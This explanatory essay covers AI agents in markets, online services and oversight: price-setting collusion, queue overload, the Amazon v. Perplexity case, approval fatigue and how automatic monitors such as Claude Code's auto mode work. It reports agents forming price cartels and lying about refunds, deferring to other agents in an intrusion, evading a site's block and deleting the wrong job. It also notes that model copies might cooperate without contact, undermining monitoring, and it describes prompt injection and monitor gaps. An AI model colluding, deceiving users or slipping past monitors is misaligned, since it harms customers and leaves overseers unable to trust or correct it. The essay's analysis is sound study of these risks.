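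Other ways of using the same technology produce competition. Bichler and colleagues studied identical goods, where sellers are most tempted to undercut each other. They tested ordinary learning algorithms, most of which adjust prices according to past profits. After ten million rounds, 25 of 28 pairings had settled at competitive prices. Language-model agents that saw both sellers' past prices and named one price each round kept prices high. Those that saw a summary of their own results and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

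The second arrangement is also cheaper to run, because it calls the model less often. A merchant might choose between the two on cost alone and never learn that the choice affected what customers paid. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators who examine only an agent's model and instructions will miss part of what caused those prices.

Merchants can't rely on asking the agent either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, and that collusion was illegal and unethical. Several merchants could each ask that question in good faith, accept the answer and still end up charging their customers too much. Buyers would then lose the protection of a competitive market, without the merchants ever having had the chance to decide whether to take part.

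### Cooperation without contact

The threshold of 1 − 1/*n* assumes that one seller can undercut while the others hold their price. But if the sellers are copies of one model, each could conclude that the others will decide as it does, so that if it undercuts, they all will. It would then keep its price high even without the threat of later punishment.

This is an application of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good result. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action brings about, and one agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. The theories give different answers in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets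 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the copy makes the same choice with probability *q*, an evidential reasoner expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperation looks better once *q* exceeds 5/7 (about 0.71). A causal reasoner playing once defects whatever the value of *q*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test of which decision theory its models favour. Models that understood decision theory better agreed more often with the answer given by evidential decision theory, and a model also agreed with it more often when it reasoned more before answering. Anthropic notes that such models might cooperate with one another without interacting directly, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

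These were answers to written puzzles, and behaviour may not match them. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy but did not cooperate. They defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Some researchers also expect training by reward to favour causal reasoning, because such training reinforces actions that bring about a high reward. It is therefore reasonable to worry that copies could collude without communicating, but there is little direct evidence of this so far.

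### Training against both conflict and collusion

Developers can change how agents treat one another. Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated vending business. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and showed none of the other misconduct. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared, but Andon Labs still found some price-fixing.

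Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects any such training to involve a trade-off. Agents that learn to work for a group may be too quick to drop their own user's task for the group's. OpenAI believes training agents to work under other agents helped produce the deference seen in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that learn to stick firmly to their task may fight anything that interferes with it, as the three copies rewriting one program did.

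Requiring agents to consult their users before accepting any agreement with other agents would avoid part of this trade-off. This rule would have protected the users who wanted Go and TypeScript, because they stood to lose from the contest. It would do much less for the customers of a price cartel, because the user who has to approve the agreement is the seller.

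## Services and rules that assumed a human visitor

In Anthropic's experiment, agents sent 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs because asking took them no effort. Many institutions rely on the effort of asking to limit how many requests they get. A journal needs no rule against submitting fifty papers a year, because hardly anyone can write that many. A council can invite comments from a whole town because most residents won't take the time to send one.

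Rules about who may enter a site also often assumed a person at a screen. Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser, have been in court since November 2025 over whether customers may send software to shop for them.

### How effort rations attention

Suppose a company pays £500 for each report of a genuine security flaw, and writing a report takes £50 worth of the sender's time. A sender who cares only about money will send a report if the chance of payment is above 10%. If a language model cuts the cost of writing to 50p, any report with better than a one in 1,000 chance becomes worth sending. If checking each report still takes £100 worth of an expert's time, and every report has that one in 1,000 chance, the company spends £100,000 on checking for each real flaw.

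Effort therefore keeps the numbers down and deters people who doubt their own report, but it also stops people who have a good claim but little time or poor English. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to challenge unfair charges for their users and to give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy can now afford. Suppose an airline owes refunds to 1,000 passengers but pays only the 200 who persist with its form. If agents filled in the form for all 1,000, the airline would get five times as many claims, all of them valid. Its staff might be overwhelmed, but the airline would have little ground to object because it owes the money.

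### A queue with one reviewer

Overload can arrive suddenly. If one reviewer handles an average of 10 items a day and an average of *λ* new items arrive each day, a standard queueing model gives an average time from arrival to completion of 1/(10 − *λ*) days, as long as *λ* is below 10. This time rises sharply as *λ* approaches 10.

| Arrivals a day | Average time per item | Average number of unfinished items |
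|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

An increase of only 19%, from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5, makes the delay four times as long. The reviewer clears backlogs on quiet days, which become rarer as the load rises. At 12 arrivals a day, the reviewer falls behind by about two items a day, or 500 in a working year of 250 days.

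The model assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most take little time to handle while a few take very long (formally, handling times follow an exponential distribution). It also assumes that one reviewer handles them in order and never speeds up, and that nobody withdraws an item. If every item took exactly the same time to handle, the average time at 9.5 arrivals a day would fall from 2 days to about 1, but the limit would still be 10 a day.

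Real reviewers speed up when a backlog builds, but they do it by skimming and make worse decisions. Rejected items may also come back. If each item has a one in four chance of returning after review, 8 new items a day become 8/0.75, or about 10.7 reviews a day, which is past the limit. An agent told to get something accepted may resubmit it after a rejection that might discourage a person from trying again.

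### Bug reports, job applications, grants and consultations

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that much other software relies on. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was getting about two security reports a week. About 20% were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Three or four people read each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it.

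Even at half an hour each, that is 30 to 40 hours of reading for every real flaw. In earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were genuine, it would have been 10 to 13 hours. In January 2026 Stenberg ended the reward programme, which had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The team had chosen to pay strangers for finding flaws, but careless reports took too much time for it to continue, though no single sender had done much harm.

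Recognisable slop explains only a small part of the decline. Excluding that fifth of the reports would have raised the share of genuine ones from 5% to about 6%, still far below 15%. Some of the other invalid reports may have been AI text that nobody recognised, or may have come from people who trusted a chatbot's analysis and wrote it up themselves.

Job applications have increased too. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier, though some of the rise may come from a harder job market. In the queue model, a recruiter who receives 8 applications a day finishes each one half a day after it arrives. With 45% more, or 11.6 a day, the recruiter would never catch up.

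The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, decided in 2025 to limit each researcher to six grant applications a year. At least one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few people could have written that many by hand, so the agency had not needed a limit before.

Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before language models. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted more than 7.7 million of them with an automated program. Officials can group comments that share the same wording, but a language model can write each one differently, so somebody has to read them all.

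### People with chatbots and agents acting alone

Very little of this evidence involves agents. Most of the senders were probably people who had a chatbot write something and then submitted it themselves, and the student in 2017 used an ordinary script. Someone pasting in AI text still has to find the form, fill it in and submit it. If that takes five minutes, they can submit twelve an hour, and they eventually have to stop. An agent can do those steps too, so a person's time no longer limits the number of submissions.

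There are few documented cases of agents doing this by themselves. The MJ Rathbun agent sent unwanted code to matplotlib, and Anthropic's agents flooded a queue in a laboratory. Neither case shows how much of the present load comes from agents. The share seems likely to grow, since people already want to send these things and agents make it easier.

The difference affects which remedies work. A test that only a human can pass would stop some agents but not a person using a chatbot. A public ban might embarrass a person into stopping, whereas an agent can continue under a new name unless its user intervenes.

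A refundable deposit would work on both. In the security example, suppose each sender pays £50 and gets it back if the flaw is real. Sending a report is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 9%, close to the 10% that applied when people wrote reports by hand. But a student who has found a real flaw and cannot spare £50 may not report it.

Reviewers can also use AI to keep up. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, judged 21% of about 75,800 reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference to be entirely AI-generated. Using AI may clear the backlog of papers, but the researchers submitted them to get an expert's opinion.

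### What robots.txt and terms of service can settle

Automated visits also add to the load on website owners' servers. For years, owners relied partly on *robots.txt*, a text file that lists the pages automated visitors should not visit. Obeying it is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues write that most scrapers, programs that copy content from websites, respected the file and still do, but that early AI agents such as PerplexityBot ignored it. Newer agents can operate the user's own browser, which makes them hard to distinguish from the user.

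Even an agent that obeys robots.txt would get little guidance from it. A site owner can use the file to exclude particular programs or protect particular pages. The owner cannot use it to admit an agent that is buying a kettle for a customer but exclude the same software when a rival uses it to copy the catalogue.

Terms of service can be more specific, and they are a contract, so an owner can sue a customer who breaks them or close the customer's account. But how they apply to agents is still open to dispute. According to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Amazon's terms forbid "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", and whether that covers an agent making a purchase is open to interpretation. Amazon also has newer terms that require agents to identify themselves.

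The larger difficulty is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, who are mostly customers, and few shops want to sue their customers one by one. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, suggests that this is why sites prefer to hold the software's maker responsible. A site's owner can also write almost anything into its terms, so they show what the owner wants but not whether it is reasonable.

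A server owner who can prove damage may have a claim for trespass. In 2000 a US court barred an auction-comparison service from crawling eBay, where its crawler made up about 1.5% of daily traffic. In 2003 California's highest court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers. One shopper's agent would add far less than 1.5% to a site's traffic.

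### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity began shopping on Amazon in 2024 with a feature called "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods. Kaba (2025) says in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, that Perplexity agreed to stop until the companies reached terms.

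In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can log in to a customer's account and buy things. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, which appeared to Amazon's servers as the ordinary Chrome browser. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that avoided the block.

| Date | Event |
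|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues Perplexity in a federal court in California |
| 9 March 2026 | The court orders Perplexity to stop Comet's purchases on Amazon while the case continues |
| By 17 March 2026 | An appeals court puts the order on hold before it takes effect |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court cancels the order and returns the case to the lower court |
| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court leaves its ruling in place |
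| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A 2016 ruling by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, favoured Amazon. It held that Facebook could shut out Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied that rule to AI agents.

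The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as what to click next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that the person using it had accessed Amazon's site. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

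The judges also worried that, if Amazon were right, shoppers might be committing a crime by using an agent, since the Act is a criminal law as well. When a criminal law is unclear, US courts are supposed to choose the reading that favours the accused.

### How much depends on where the software runs

Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the shopping would stop without a connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's machine, and that Amazon would probably be no happier. Conversely, the essay notes, a company could send its own instructions through a customer's browser without the customer having asked for anything, and the traffic would still come from the customer's computer.

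Both points suggest that where the software runs doesn't reliably show who made the decision. Suppose two people each ask an agent to buy the same kettle from Amazon. One agent works in the buyer's browser, and the other runs a browser in its supplier's data centre. The buyers have made the same choice and Amazon receives the same order, but the August ruling clearly covers only the first agent.

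The judges kept their decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and a footnote confirms that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. Rijo therefore goes too far in saying that no statute now lets retailers bar agents.

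Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon's amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depended heavily on how Comet works, so new evidence about that could revive the hacking claim.

The ruling also does not require Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The legal dispute is mainly about what happens when someone gets around such a block.

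### What site owners stand to lose

Amazon's most sympathetic argument is about security. An agent reads whatever is on a page, and a malicious page can contain text that the model treats as instructions from its user, an attack called *prompt injection*. The browser company Brave demonstrated one in which asking Comet to summarise a Reddit page exposed the user's Gmail. If something similar happened in Amazon's shop, the company would have to deal with the fraud, and it cannot watch for compromised agents unless it can tell which visitors are agents.

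Educated Guesswork doubts that this explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious security flaws and card fraud is an easier crime. The doubt is fair, but it has little bearing on Amazon's narrower request for identification. Pretending to be Chrome is also less sinister than it sounds. Other small browsers do it because many sites work badly with browsers they do not recognise, and Chrome's own label contains the names of older rivals. But if Amazon's account is right, a new version was released a day after the block, and compatibility is a weaker excuse for that.

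Agents also create work for site owners. Amazon says it had to trace Comet's activity, build a block and then start again when the block failed. Many smaller sites have no staff to do this.

Advertising may matter more, because Amazon charges sellers to appear high in its search results and an agent can ignore those listings. Amazon says it objects in order to protect a shopping experience tailored to each customer, and it points out that Comet does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. That is a drawback, but a customer who minds can stop using Comet.

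The loss is more serious for a site whose only income is advertising. A recipe site that earns £10 per thousand visits makes £1,000 in a month with 100,000 visits. If half of its readers send agents that ignore the advertisements, it makes £500 and still pays the same for its servers. The agents make it more convenient for readers to get recipes, but the lost income could force the site to close.

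### What users stand to lose

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital civil liberties group, supported Perplexity in a court brief with Mozilla and others. Its members fear that a site that can choose its visitors' software can also forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use. Researchers and journalists also depend on automated tools. ProPublica used one to show that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers.

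Competition is the other main concern. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while an outside agent can check other shops. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief cites an estimate that obstructing airfare comparison sites cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. The estimate comes from another industry and the brief is advocacy, but the motive it describes is plausible, because a shop can lose sales to software that finds the same product for less elsewhere. The appeals court gave weight to the concern about competition, writing that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

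Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent before taking orders for it. That comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 feature well, since Perplexity placed the orders through its own accounts. Perplexity compares Comet to a browser that fills in a customer's address and card details. This is closer to how Comet works, because customers choose to use it with their own Amazon accounts. But unlike a browser filling in an address, an agent can choose between products, and its supplier could one day accept money to favour some of them, as Amazon does.

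Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, warns that relying on terms of service could also expose users to legal trouble merely for failing to check whether each site permits their software. But he also asks why the law should not support a site owner who has made their wishes perfectly clear, and he expects no easy answer.

### Terms on which agents might enter

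Pattison and colleagues propose three principles. People who are allowed to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Agents should declare their purpose and whom they act for, and sites should disclose how they treat agents. Sites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and should use the least restrictive means available.

Under these principles, Comet should have identified itself and Amazon should not have excluded it outright. Sites can easily block agents that identify themselves, so suppliers have little reason to be open unless something limits blocking. Sites, in turn, have little reason to accept such limits while agents hide their identity. A law or an industry agreement could introduce both duties at once, which neither company can do alone.

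The proposal also has to account for the number of requests agents can send. If 10,000 customers each check a shop's stock twice a day, the shop receives 20,000 requests a day. If each customer instead sends an agent that checks every minute, the shop receives 14.4 million, 720 times as many, although no agent does anything its user could not do by hand. A limit on requests per customer would solve this without excluding agents, and would fit the third principle.

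It is less clear whether lost advertising counts as a concrete harm. If it does, almost any commercial site could exclude agents, but if it doesn't, the recipe site needs another source of income.

### Agents that bargain over copyright

Sites could charge the agents. The recipe site earns a penny per visit from advertising, so an agent that paid a penny would leave it no worse off. People rarely make such small deals because negotiating costs more than the deal is worth. If a licence is worth £2 to a reader but takes £50 of somebody's time to arrange, it won't happen. Two agents might arrange the same licence for a fraction of a penny.

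Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) build on this idea in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, proposing that agents acting for authors and for users negotiate access to a work, credit for its author and payment. About 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies existed by April 2026. The best-known involve large organisations. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, for example, is reportedly worth over $250 million. A single photographer has little hope of negotiating such a deal, and might gain most from an agent that could.

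Perplexity has paid for content in Comet through an agreement with Gannett that covers more than 200 local newspapers. Other publishers have sued Perplexity for copying their content. Publishers can evidently bargain with the company, but so far only if they are big enough to negotiate or sue.

Jurcys and Fenwick expect agents in such a market to collude, come into conflict and fail to coordinate. They want legal rules, technical standards and an institution to supervise the market as a whole. Collusion is a reasonable worry, because pricing agents in experiments have readily kept prices high.

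US courts have not settled when an AI company needs permission to train on copyrighted work. Where it needs none, an author's software agent can ask for payment but has little to bargain with. The author could still charge for access to the site, but this works only if agents that haven't paid can't get in by posing as human readers.

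## Human approval and automatic monitoring

A shop can see what an agent orders but not whether the agent's user wanted it. The people who run the agent can check this more easily because they have the user's instructions. They can ask the user to approve each action, or use software to monitor the agent and flag possible problems.

Either kind of oversight takes several steps. Something has to record what the agent does, and a person or program has to read the record and recognise trouble. Then someone with the power to stop the agent has to do so in time. If one step fails, the others may be useless. Knight Capital's system, for example, sent emails about its fault, but staff generally did not read them.

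### How often people approve without reading

The usual way to keep a *human in the loop* is an approval prompt. The agent proposes an action and carries it out only if the user allows it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. To investigate further, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, showed a clearly dangerous command in one prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when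 it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is called approval fatigue. The testers did not own the code, so developers protecting their own work may do better. Even so, 13.6% is very low for people who knew they were in a test.

Approving prompts without reading them can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a user sees 200 prompts a day, needs ten seconds to read each one properly, and one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Reading them all takes 33 minutes a day, and a harmful one appears about every 50 days, so the user spends about 28 hours reading for each harmful prompt caught. That time is well spent if the command would have deleted a company's database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file.

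Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approval prompts or chosen not to be asked again about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off.

### What experienced users do instead

People hand over more as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

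Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting weaken it as evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt to steer the work might still miss a harmful command.

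Watching agents also gets harder as they work for longer, because few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an agent has more room to go wrong. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

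### Green's critique of human oversight

Governments already relied on human approval before coding agents existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in official decisions. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require. They tend to defer to a computer's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*, and their approval can become a formality.

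Green also argues that such a policy can do harm even if everybody follows it. Having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security, so an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm fails, the front-line employee who signed off takes the blame instead of the agency and its supplier. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

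These policies mostly concern algorithms that advise officials rather than agents that take actions themselves, but the argument about blame applies to agents with little change. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, and in a real company they could have been blamed for approving them.

Oversight can also fail when the approver is paying attention. A prompt to approve cancelling booking 4182 doesn't show that the booking belongs to a stranger. The wrong person may give the approval, as happened before Ash wiped its email setup. In a market crash, the damage may be done before anyone can read a prompt. A user may also understand the request and approve it because the harm will fall on someone else.

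### When people do intervene usefully

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions. Users see one plan per task, and it concerns something they have an opinion about. The 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans, though many rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a mistake in the plan.

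Other cases support this. Green notes one in which staff did override an algorithm's errors. In two others, one person had a single clear decision to make. Ash's owner ended its escalating concessions with one message, and the maintainer of myNetwork rejected an agent's code after a warning from a volunteer.

Keeping alarms rare is probably not enough if people aren't also given a clear choice. Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

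Agents could ask for approval much less often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked only about those, the user with 200 prompts a day would see about two. The agent would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and for whom. Cancelling a gym booking looks easy to reverse if the user can book again, but it wasn't easy to reverse for the stranger in Melbourne.

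### How automatic monitors work

An automatic monitor is a program that reads what an agent does and either raises an alarm or blocks the action. The monitor is now often a language model itself. It may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Claude Code's monitor, called auto mode, replaced approval prompts as the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the user's project, without a check. Most other actions go to a *classifier*, a language model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, and applies more than twenty rules. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, and treats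 anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it.

Some of the rules protect people other than the user. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier is designed to block this because the job might be someone else's. A similar check at the Melbourne gym might have saved the stranger's place.

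A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and alerts the user, or ends the program if no user is present.

OpenAI's monitor for its own staff's agents reviewed whole conversations after they had finished, according to Blockchain News's report on OpenAI's March 2026 account.

| | Approval prompt | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor, March 2026 |
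|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The proposed action | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The whole conversation, including written reasoning and results |
| First reviewer | The user | A language model | A language model |
| What raises an alarm | The user's own suspicion | A risky action the user did not authorise | Unusual behaviour, sorted by severity |
| Who can intervene | The user | The classifier, then the user | Safety and security staff |
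| When | Before the action | Before the action | Review within 30 minutes of the end of the conversation |

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards allows the monitor to analyze how the whole task developed, and false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work. A review half an hour later is soon enough to stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but it can't prevent the first one.

### How much monitors catch

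Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 943 (89.6%), so review by a tired human would have added almost nothing to the classifier on these commands.

Anthropic makes and sells the product, and it chose the commands. Actions that agents attempted in real work are a harder test. Of 52 that went beyond what users wanted, auto mode missed 17%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, which suggests that the monitor, too, has difficulty inferring limits that users leave unstated.

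Evidence from everyday use favours the monitor but is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

The benefit of a monitor also depends on the agent it watches. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 720 prompt injections on each of three Claude models, and none succeeded under auto mode. Without any monitor, only 0.09% succeeded, or about two of 2,160, so the models resisted nearly all of them unaided. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review was associated with a much larger drop, from 19% to about 6%.

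Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. It acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for the rare user who carefully reads every prompt.

### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 112 is real, and it misses ten harmful actions. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, the checking takes about 336 hours a day, which would occupy 48 people working seven-hour days.

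In general, if a fraction *p* of actions is harmful and the monitor flags a fraction *s* of harmful actions and *f* of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harmful actions are a tiny share of all actions (*p*), the false alarm rate (*f*) matters far more than the share of harmful actions the monitor catches (*s*). Catching every harmful action would add only ten real alarms a day, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

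Auto mode's classifier makes this trade-off in two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and the second reasons at more length about what the first flags. The table applies Anthropic's measured rates to the same million actions.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Hours to check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 1 in 112 | 336 |
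| Auto mode, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | About 85,100 | 1 in 911 | 2,836 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | About 4,080 | 1 in 49 | 136 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the alarms but lets through ten more harmful actions a day. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who checks the alarms. A reviewer who sees 48 false alarms for each real one may start to skim, much like a user clicking through prompts.

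Auto mode largely avoids this by sending the alarm back to the agent, so after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again. If false alarms were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, three harmless actions in a row would all trigger one about once in 16 million tries, and users would almost never see them. In practice users will see them more often, because an agent that retries nearly the same action will probably trigger the same false alarm.

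### Sorting alarms by severity

When people have to check alarms, they can start with the most severe ones. Suppose ten of the day's 100 harmful actions are severe, such as deleting a customer's only records. The monitor catches nine of them and gives every alarm a severity score. Eight of the nine score in the top category, along with 2% of the false alarms, or about 200.

The reviewers now have 208 urgent alarms, which take one person about seven hours to check, and one in 26 is real. That day they see eight of the ten severe actions, which would otherwise be scattered among 10,000 alarms. But one severe action is among the less urgent alarms, and nobody may ever look at the 81 minor harms the monitor caught. Checking a random 300 of the remaining alarms would take another ten hours and find two or three real ones, enough to estimate roughly what the sorting misses.

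Sorting alerts by severity fails if the monitor rates a new kind of harm too low. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations at OpenAI raised moderate alarms that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. Nothing very serious may have happened, or the monitor may have missed it. Blockchain News reports that the monitor caught every case employees had reported, but employees tend to notice the obvious cases.

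By October 2026 OpenAI had added more layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. Quick checks can then cover everything, and slower ones can be kept for the few cases that look serious.

People need AI's help to review agents' records because the records are so long. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, a person would take about 50 hours to read a million tokens. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) estimate that the investigators' AI analysis cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, which few businesses would pay to investigate something as minor as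 a cancelled gym booking.

Automated auditors also raise false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which the auditors caught about 98% of cases where an agent had cheated to get a high score, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real ones, so 40% of the alarms were real. If cheating is much rarer in ordinary records, a far smaller share of the same auditors' alarms would be real.

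UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitorability is declining in recent models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and a similar review by METR (2026) found gaps in Anthropic's.

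### Harm that no single agent causes

A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss harm that arises only from the agents' combined actions. Suppose it flags any agent that sends a website more than 100 requests a minute. If 2,000 agents each send 30, it flags none of them, but the site receives 60,000 requests a minute and may stop working. Lowering the limit to 20 would flag all of these agents, but it would also flag a lone agent sending a harmless 30 requests a minute.

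Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from single agents to a group. A group may be hard to monitor even if each member is easy to monitor, and it may be able to do things that no member can do alone. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the claim about what groups can do, since agents used discoveries that others had shared. It is poor evidence that monitoring agents individually fails, because OpenAI's monitors did not cover those runs. If they had, they might well have caught each agent from its written reasoning.

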